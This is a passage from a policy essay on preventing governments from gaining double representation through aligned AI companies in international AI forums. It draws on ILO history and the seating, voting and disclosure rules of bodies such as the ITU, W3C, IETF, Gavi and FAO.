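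The employers had much more success in the Governing Body, where each group elects its own members. Louis (2019), in *Who Decides?*, reports that after 1954 other members made every effort to keep Soviet employers and workers from winning election. They succeeded for more than four decades. A Russian employer first joined at the end of the 1990s, and a Chinese employer and worker soon afterwards, all as deputy members without a vote. The Soviet and Chinese governments had seats there by right as major industrial powers, but neither had a second voice.

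Election by the employers' group therefore limited double representation more than any credentials challenge did. It was also an imprecise method. Russia had private companies by the early 1990s, but the other employers did not elect a Russian until years later, and then gave him no vote.

### The United States leaves

On 5 November 1975 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, gave the ILO two years' notice that the United States would leave. One of his four complaints was "the erosion of tripartite representation". The other three were that the ILO condemned human rights abuses selectively, ignored its own procedures for investigating them and spent too much time on politics. The United States left in November 1977 and returned in 1980.

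According to Beigbeder, Kissinger admitted in his letter that only a minority of countries had relatively independent employer and worker groups, but said that the United States could not accept government domination of those groups within the ILO. *The United States and the ILO*, a British government paper from 1977, read the complaint as mainly about growing government control in the Third World, since communist governments had always had such control.

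In an earlier draft, attached to Connor's *Future Relations with the International Labor Organization (ILO)* (1975), the Labor and Commerce departments wrote that the non-government groups had been losing autonomy ever since the 1959 procedures weakened the Employers' Group's authority over committee seats. They also criticized a plan to distribute government seats on the Governing Body by region, because it could split employers and workers along the same lines. They seem to have cared more about whether other employers could refuse to sit with a Soviet factory director than about who had appointed him.

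Beigbeder doubts that this complaint was decisive, because the United States had accepted the erosion for years. The immediate cause was the Conference's June 1975 decision to give observer status to the Palestine Liberation Organization. American unions were also pressing for withdrawal, and President Jimmy Carter needed their support for his energy bill and the Panama Canal treaties. Kissinger opposed leaving. Adams's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records him telling the UN secretary-general that Congress would not pay for a labour organisation "when our own labor people oppose it".

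When the Conference admitted the Palestinian observers, the American worker delegates walked out. The American employer and government delegates also left, but only for the rest of the day. According to the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for Economic Affairs (Seidman) to President Ford* (1975), the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, refused to support any more payments to the ILO until the government gave notice of withdrawal. The government followed the federation's lead, so a private group shaped its government's position, although someone watching the walkout might have concluded that Washington had ordered all four delegates to leave.

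The US withdrawal hurt the ILO without restoring the independence of its delegates. The ILO lost a quarter of its budget and abolished 110 posts. In 1978 the Conference rejected a resolution condemning Israel. Beigbeder counts this as a small success for the United States, but he found no constitutional reform.

The current dispute over American funding is a clearer example of employers acting independently. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Trump administration left dozens of international organisations in January 2026, but that officials named the ILO among the bodies where they wanted to compete with China for influence. The United States still fell behind on its dues, and in June the ILO cancelled the appointment of an American official as deputy head, according to Le Poidevin and Farge (2026), in *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues*.

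In September ten trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the administration to resume its support for the ILO. They argued that withdrawal could weaken American influence abroad (Singsit, 2026, *US trade associations urge Trump to restore ILO funding*). In the 1970s, when the Chamber supplied the American employer delegate, it was prepared to leave the ILO. This time it publicly opposed its government's conduct, though it appealed to American interests in doing so.

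### How far the comparison with AI holds

The ILO gave each member four delegates, so a government that controlled its employer and worker delegates could at most double its votes. If every government had done so, countries would still have had equal votes, but employers and workers would have lost their representation. AI forums have no such limit, so unequal numbers, such as the six American voices and two French ones at Évian, add to the risk from government control. Oersted's remedy would not have corrected this inequality, because he wanted employers to be free of their governments and did not need to consider how many came from each country, which the ILO had already fixed.

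The ILO's arguments about independence apply more directly. Every large AI company would pass the Office's test, since even Alibaba is clearly distinct from the Chinese cabinet. Oersted's requirement that employers be free from government direction is much harder to meet, and Alibaba and Anthropic might both fail it. The McNair committee's experience suggests that a strict version would exclude most of the companies that a forum's members want to hear from.

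These disputes were mostly about who had appointed a delegate and who could give him orders. In Windmuller's account, nobody used voting records to show that Kaulin or Andreev had always sided with Moscow. In the terms used for companies earlier, the employers questioned free appointment and freedom from compulsion, but not independent conduct. In 1936 they had little conduct to examine because the first Soviet employer had only just arrived. AI forums that keep records could examine how company delegates act over time.

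Other delegates also knew that the Soviet employers were state officials, so they were unlikely to be impressed when those employers agreed with Moscow. The harm came from the Soviet employers' votes. Companies have no vote in the main AI forums, so the precedent is a better guide to a future AI body that votes than to an informal event such as a leaders' lunch.

AI companies also lack anything like the ILO's employer and worker groups, whose members come from different countries. La Hovary compares the groups to political parties, because their members tend to vote with the group rather than with their country. In 2023, during a dispute over the right to strike, all 14 regular worker members of the Governing Body signed one letter and all 14 regular employer members signed another, according to the ILO's request to the International Court of Justice (2023) for an opinion. An employer in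 such a group answers to its other members as well as to his government. AI companies could form a group too, but if its members elected their representatives, the many American companies would have a good chance of electing Americans.

If a forum invites companies but has no credentials procedure, a Kenyan or Dutch delegate has no formal way to object to any of them. The ILO's procedure at least forced governments to defend their choice of delegates in public. It seldom led to a delegate's removal, because members usually cared more about keeping every country in the organisation than about delegates' independence from their governments. Governments would probably make the same choice if a challenge to an AI company threatened to drive away the United States or China.

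Accepting the Soviet employer delegates did not guarantee that every country would stay in the ILO. The Soviet Union stopped attending even though its employers had been accepted, and the United States later left, partly because it thought the ILO had been too willing to accept delegates like these. Both countries had more important reasons for leaving. Even so, a forum that overlooks a company's dependence on its government to please one great power may still lose that power, and may give another an excuse to leave.

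## Seating rules that limit double representation

The ILO judged each delegate's independence individually and almost never removed anyone. A forum can instead write its rules so that an aligned company adds less to its home state's influence, whatever the reason for the alignment. Several international bodies already have such rules, although most adopted them for other purposes. The AI forums have been slower to adopt them. The AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page says that members meet once a year and issue joint calls to action, but it mentions no limit on the number of members from one country and no duty to declare interests.

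### Company members without a vote

The simplest rule lets companies take part but reserves votes for governments. Under the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), companies can join one of its three sectors, such as the one for technical standards, as "Sector Members". They may "participate fully" in that sector's work, chair its meetings and take part in adopting its recommendations. But each state has one vote, and ITU Resolution 145 describes the right to vote as "strictly limited to Member States".

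Companies that side with their government therefore give it no extra votes, but they can add speaking time, drafts and the appearance of broad support. A company engineer who chairs a meeting has some control over which draft the others discuss, and ITU groups usually settle technical standards by agreement rather than by a vote. Huawei, for example, presented New IP at the ITU alongside a Chinese ministry without needing a vote.

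The ITU also gives governments control over which companies join. Under the convention reproduced in ITU's *Terms & Conditions*, a company must be "approved by the Member State concerned", which in practice is the country where it is headquartered. Anthropic, for example, would need approval from the US government, which it has sued. This requirement undermines free appointment, and the ITU could drop it without giving companies any votes.

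The UN Global Dialogue divides the work in a similar way. Companies join its discussions, but only governments will negotiate the "common understandings" planned for the second session in 2027, under the UN General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The chairs must take other participants' contributions into account. A company could still influence the text, but it would have to persuade a government to propose its wording.

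### Limits by nationality and affiliation

The same resolution created the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI and allows "no more than two selected candidates of the same nationality or affiliation". A country can therefore have at most two members, however large its AI industry.

In June 2025, the United Nations (2025) circulated a draft that limited how many panel members could share a nationality, but not how many could share an employer. Under it, Google could have had a British, an Indian and a Canadian employee on the panel, plus several more of other nationalities. The final text allows Google two employees in total.

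Even the final text does not cover the tie that matters most for double representation, the one between an employer and its home state. A Canadian who works for OpenAI counts as Canadian, although the US government has strong influence over her employer. Two Americans and six foreigners, each from a different American company, would satisfy both limits. To prevent this, a forum would have to count each employee towards both her own country and her employer's home state.

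ICANN, which manages internet domain names, limits directors by region rather than by country. Its bylaws allow no more than five directors from any one of five world regions, not counting the president, so Americans could still hold nearly a third of the board. The bylaws also bar national government officials from serving as directors. That rule would have excluded Alfred Kaulin, the Soviet official who represented employers at the ILO in 1936, but perhaps not the factory directors who came after him. It would not exclude a private executive whose company depends on government licences.

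### One vote for related companies

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, bars companies from gaining extra votes through subsidiaries. W3C's *Process Document* (2023) treats two members as related if one is a subsidiary of the other, if both are "subsidiaries of a common entity", or if they have an employment or consulting contract that affects their participation. Related members must disclose the relationship, and they share one vote when a W3C group votes. W3C revised its process in 2025, and PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* reports that a group of related members now keeps its right to vote in elections and appeals as long as one of them is in good standing.

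Under this rule, Google and Google DeepMind would share a vote. OpenAI and Anthropic would have one vote each, because neither controls the other and the American government owns neither. The rule therefore prevents a company from getting a second vote through a subsidiary, but a state could still gain several votes through separate companies.

An AI forum could extend the definition to governments, so that a state and a company it controls counted as related. W3C's test for a subsidiary, "effective control and/or majority ownership", would then cover China Mobile, a state-owned company, and CAICT, the state research institute that a limit on company seats would miss. At the ITU's summit in July 2026, CAICT launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

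DeepSeek would probably not count as related to the Chinese state, because state investors have paid for less than 5% of the company. A 1% golden share would also fail the ownership test, although a forum could decide that the share's veto amounts to effective control of a subsidiary.

W3C's test for contracts would be the most useful one to extend. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June 2026 could affect what the company says about testing or release, but they are not a consulting contract. If the definition covered any agreement with a government that affects participation, Anthropic and most other large American developers would be related to Washington on those subjects. The forum would then have to decide whether to keep hearing them as separate voices.

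### Individuals with a limit per employer

In the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where people take part as individuals, the main safeguard against a dominant employer is how the organisation chooses its leaders. Each year, a nominating committee reviews about half of the positions on the two main leadership bodies and proposes one candidate for each position, whom another body must confirm (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020, *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*).

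The committee has ten voting members, drawn at random from experienced volunteers. According to the IETF, the rules ensure that "no more than two volunteers with the same primary affiliation are chosen". Even if hundreds of a company's employees volunteered, the company would have at most two of the ten votes. An appendix to the IETF document that updated the entry requirements contains calculations of the risk that one organisation could capture the committee, with and without this limit.

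Unlike the other rules, the random draw prevents both companies and governments from choosing the delegate. Beijing might stop an engineer from travelling, but it could not be sure which engineer would replace him.

However, the limit of two seats per employer does not cap the total held by employers from one country. Suppose that half of a large pool of volunteers work for American companies and that no employer has enough of them for the limit to matter. A random draw of ten would then give American companies six or more seats 38% of the time. Most of those volunteers would probably vote on technical merit, but the limit would not stop Washington from influencing their votes if it could direct their employers.

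### Separate seats for richer and poorer countries

Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, reserves two of its board's 27 voting seats, about 7% of the votes, for vaccine manufacturers. Gavi's statutes (2018) give one seat to the industry in industrialised countries and the other to the industry in developing countries. If the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

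Each group of companies chooses its own representative. Under Gavi's *By-Laws of October 29, 2008* (2020), the nominating committee can refuse someone who lacks the minimum qualifications or whose group did not follow its own selection process, but the full board can overrule the committee. This check is narrower than the ILO's because it does not cover whether the delegate is independent of a government.

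The division guarantees a seat for companies from poorer countries, which an election by all manufacturers might not, but it does not ensure that the seat is shared among countries. In June 2026, a Gavi committee recommended Mahima Datla, who runs the Indian company Biological E, for the developing-country seat (Gavi, 2026). The previous holder, Sai Prasad, came from another Indian company, Bharat Biotech.

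Copying this rule for AI could give an extra voice to the United States and China, the two states that cause most of the worry, even though the rule is meant to spread influence. The industrialised-country seat would probably go to an American company, since the United States would have the most candidates and the best-known ones. China calls itself a developing country, so one of its companies could win the other seat. The forum could avoid this by excluding companies whose home states already produce most of the world's leading models, but both countries would object.

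A government can also lose its seat on Gavi's board while companies keep theirs. Devex's *Scoop* reported that the United States lost its place on the board after it failed to pledge money. Gavi explained that donor governments divide their five seats among themselves according to financial commitments. If an American executive then held the industry seat, the United States would be represented on the board only by a company, instead of by both a company and the government.

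### Either the organisation or its members

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has the most direct rule against counting the same interest twice. The European Union has been a member since 1991, alongside its member states. The *Constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations* (1945), as later amended, provides that when the EU votes, "its Member States shall not exercise theirs, and conversely". The EU casts as many votes as it has member states entitled to vote at the meeting. If all 27 are entitled, the EU and its member states have 27 votes in total, whether the EU or the states cast them.

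The arrangement depends on how the EU and its members divide legal powers. When it applied, the EU had to declare which subjects its members had transferred to it, and the members keep all other powers. For each meeting, the EU and its members file a list of who has competence and who votes on each agenda item. In FAO's *Statement of Competence and Voting Rights* (2025), for a Council session that July, the member states vote on every item, including two on which they share powers with the EU. FAO's *Statement of Competence and Voting Rights* (2023) follows the same format for the full Conference.

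If an AI forum applied the rule to companies, a government and its companies would share one vote and announce before each agenda item which of them would cast it. A company aligned with its government would then add nothing to that vote, and a state with five companies would have one vote, the same as a state with none.

But governments have not transferred legal powers to companies, so a company and its government would have to invent a way to divide the votes. They might agree that the company votes on technical tests and the government on everything else. The rule would also put the most independent companies at a disadvantage. If Anthropic disagreed with Washington on chip exports, it could not vote whenever Washington did, although that disagreement is a good reason to give it a separate seat. The FAO rule suits two participants who openly share an interest, but a company that shares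 one with its government is likely to deny it.

The EU also found the rule hard to operate. EU Monitor's *The role of the European Union in the Food and Agriculture Organisation* describes internal arrangements for agreeing on positions, speaking and casting votes, including cases where an EU position covers only part of a subject. Two EU institutions with lawyers and offices in Rome can manage these arrangements, but a government and five rival companies would find it much harder.

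### The fifteen-member example under four rules

The hypothetical body of ten states and five companies shows how much some of these rules would affect voting power, assuming that a government directs its companies. By the same measure as before, a state with three companies has a voting power of 0.773 without any limit, while every other member has 0.117.

If only the ten states vote, each keeps the 0.246 it had before the companies joined. The FAO rule would give the same figure, because each state and its companies would share one vote.

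**One company per home state.** Five states now have one company each, so five pairs cast two votes each and five states cast one. A proposal needs eight of the 15 votes to pass. A pair decides the outcome when the others cast six or seven votes in favour. Each of these totals occurs in 84 of the 512 ways the others can vote, so the pair's power is 168/512, or 0.328. A state without a company decides the outcome only when the others split seven to seven, which happens in 80 of 512 cases, so its power is 0.156.

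The limit greatly reduces the advantage of the strongest state, but a state with a company still has 2.1 times the power of one without. The five states without companies would also be better off if companies had no votes.

If the five companies share one seat, they elect its delegate by majority. Three of them come from the same state, so those three can choose the delegate. The forum has 11 votes, and a proposal needs six to pass. The state and the delegate always vote together, so they decide the outcome whenever four or five of the other nine states are in favour. This happens in 126 + 126 = 252 of the 512 ways those nine states can vote, a share of 0.492. The share for each of the other states is 0.219.

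The figure of 0.492 is exactly twice 0.246, so the shared seat preserves the doubling. It reduces the number of company votes from five to one, but whoever controls a majority of the companies controls that vote, and the two companies from elsewhere can no longer vote the other way. If the delegate were independent, every participant would have 0.246, the same as each state has without a company seat, so adding the companies' vote would not reduce the states' voting power.

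A forum could keep the shared seat but change how the companies fill it. For example, the delegate might need support from companies in at least three home states, or might have to abstain when the companies cannot agree. Companies from the same home state could also share one vote within the group, so that three American companies could not outvote one French company and one Japanese company.

Under a rule of separate majorities, a proposal needs six of the ten states and three of the five companies. If one state's companies hold three of the company seats and vote with it, that state has a veto, and a proposal always fails when it votes no. When it votes yes, the company majority is certain, and the proposal passes if at least five of the other nine states agree, which has a probability of exactly one half. The state's power is therefore 0.5. The other states have 0.137 each, and the two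 remaining companies have none.

This rule gives one state the power to block everything, although it appears to protect states because no number of companies can outvote them. Also limiting each home state to one company would remove the veto. A state with a company would then have 0.275 and a state without one 0.158.

| Rule | State with aligned company or companies | State without |
|---|---|---|
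| Five company votes, three from one state | 0.773 | 0.117 |
| No company votes | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| One company per home state | 0.328 | 0.156 |
| One shared seat, controlled by one state's companies | 0.492 | 0.219 |
| Separate majorities, three company seats from one state | 0.500, with a veto | 0.137 |
| Separate majorities, one company per home state | 0.275 | 0.158 |

Removing company votes is the only rule that makes the states equal without anyone having to judge who controls whom. But it also takes the vote away from independent companies, including those that might have sided with a small country against their own government.

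### Declaring ties to governments

Disclosure rules don't change who gets a seat, but they help other participants judge how much to discount what they hear. The rule for the UN's scientific panel grew stricter as diplomats negotiated it. The United Nations draft of June 2025 encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and the draft of 17 July required it. The final resolution covers financial, professional and personal interests and requires members to keep their declarations up to date.

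A company delegate would need to declare more specific things, some of them much easier to check than others.

| Tie to the home state | What outsiders could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| State shareholdings | Company registers and stock exchange filings | Private shareholder agreements |
| Government contracts | Published procurement records | Classified work |
| Licences and investigations | Court filings and public notices | Pending applications and private letters |
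| Promises about future models | Published agreements | Unpublished terms |
| Instructions for the meeting | Very little | Nearly everything, including hints |

The last line of the declaration, on government instructions, is the most important, but a company that answers it honestly could break China's intelligence law or American secrecy rules. A company's statement that it has received no instructions is therefore weak evidence if its government could have ordered it to keep such instructions secret.

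A forum could instead ask each company whether its home state can legally forbid it to answer honestly. A foreign lawyer could check the reply against published law, without the company's help. The forum would then know whether the state has that power, but not whether it has used it.

#### Who would check

The home government is the worst choice to verify a company's declaration of its government ties, because it is the other party to those ties. Rival companies have a motive to check the declaration and often know enough to do so, but they would also have reasons to make groundless accusations. A forum's secretariat is more neutral, though it could not demand documents from Alibaba or the Pentagon.

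Candidates for the UN panel faced more checks than candidates for most bodies. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The United States still complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The three agencies' review did not settle either complaint, and outsiders could not easily judge whether the complaints were justified.

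Publishing the declarations would probably help more than another confidential review. Journalists, rivals and researchers could check them against company registers and court records, and any participant could challenge an omission. A small committee with no members from the company's home state could then decide whether a tie was proven, disproven or impossible to verify. Ties would often be impossible to verify, but ministers would still learn something from that finding.

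Penalties would have limited effect. If companies could lose their seats for hiding a contract, most would declare it. But an executive who faces prosecution at home for revealing a government instruction will let the company lose its seat in Geneva instead.

### Stepping aside

Gavi has tried two versions of recusal. In one, in 2011, it asked the vaccine makers' representatives to leave the room before the board discussed whether to fund vaccines against additional diseases. According to Klabbers (2025), in *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*, the companies considered this too harsh because they could have told the board how long production would take, and because other participants, including governments, also had a financial interest in the decision.

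In later years the manufacturers could stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote. Gavi eventually applied this rule to every organisation that might receive money from a decision, and it records each abstention in the minutes. Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012) reports that the manufacturers also decided not to seek reappointment to the executive committee, where they had held a seat since 2008.

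The minutes of Gavi (2025) record that members tabled standing declarations of interest, and that those with a candidate for a committee post did not discuss or vote on that appointment. The 14 people appointed to the committee for market-sensitive decisions included none of the industry's representatives.

Recusal works at Gavi because the test is narrow, asking only whether an organisation could receive money from the decision. An AI forum that asked delegates to step aside whenever their home state had an interest would lose nearly all of them, because the United States and China have an interest in almost everything it would discuss. Nvidia would have to leave the debate on chip exports and Anthropic the debate on testing, although these are the subjects they know most about.

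Gavi's later version would keep their expertise, but it removes only a vote, and companies have no vote in the main AI forums. Under a more useful version, an executive whose government is a party to the dispute could speak after declaring the connection, but could not chair the item or write the first draft. If the forum were discussing the US government's power to cut off foreign users, Anthropic could explain what happened to its customers in June 2026, but someone from another country would draft the text.

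In a forum that votes, the number of votes needed to pass a proposal must also fall when a member recuses itself. Suppose that three companies from one state recuse themselves in the fifteen-member body. If a majority of the remaining 12, or seven votes, is enough, their government's voting power falls from 0.773 to 0.226. But if a proposal still needs eight votes, each absent company counts as a vote against. A random proposal would then pass 19% of the time, compared with 39% if seven votes were enough. A government that wanted to stop a proposal could therefore benefit from its companies' recusal. Gavi avoids this by counting only members who are present and voting.

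### Would limits shut out the companies that matter?

A cap on American companies would exclude some of the world's most important AI developers. If American companies had only one seat, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia would compete for it, and the losers might be less willing to share test data or adopt the forum's standards. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* raises a similar concern that the UN panel's limit of two may exclude world-class experts.

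A forum loses much less by limiting companies' votes and drafting posts than by limiting their attendance. Six American companies can give evidence on their safety tests without each having a vote on the result. Companies' cooperation may also depend less on having seats than they suggest. Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Countries that ignored those standards risked being blacklisted in financial markets. If AI standards controlled access to the European or Indian market, a company would have reason to follow them even if it hadn't helped write them. Altman told the leaders at Évian not to cede their responsibilities to AI labs like his.

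A limit on seats can also exclude dissenters. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about selling chips to China, so members of a forum that seats both can hear that American industry is divided. If there were room for only one, they might hear only from an American company that agrees with its government. The risk is greatest if the US government picks the company, since it has every reason to pick one that agrees with it. Drawing lots among qualified companies, as the IETF does among volunteers, would prevent that. Rotation would also work, although a company that expects to need the government's help next year may side with it even if the government didn't pick the company.

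### Would companies move or use their governments?

A company could try to escape a national limit by registering elsewhere. Changing the registration is fairly cheap, so a rule based only on the place of incorporation would fail quickly. W3C's test of effective control would catch the easiest trick, which would be for Google to take the American seat and Google DeepMind the British one.

A rule based on headquarters would not catch a company like Manus, which moved its headquarters to Singapore but remained within Beijing's reach. The forum would have to ask which state can stop the company's products, money or people. If two states can, the company could count towards both states' limits. A company that moved its staff, computers and owners far enough to escape its former home state's control would count only towards its new state's limit.

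Companies excluded from a forum can also act through their governments. OpenAI could lobby the US government without a seat, and its engineers could join the American delegation.

The other countries would still be better off, because they would hear that position once, from a government they could bargain with, and would not mistake the company's agreement for a second opinion. To learn where the position came from, they would also need a declaration from the government, which could list the company employees in its delegation and the companies that supplied text for its proposals. Governments rarely volunteer such lists, and those that rely most on their companies' advice would have the most to reveal.
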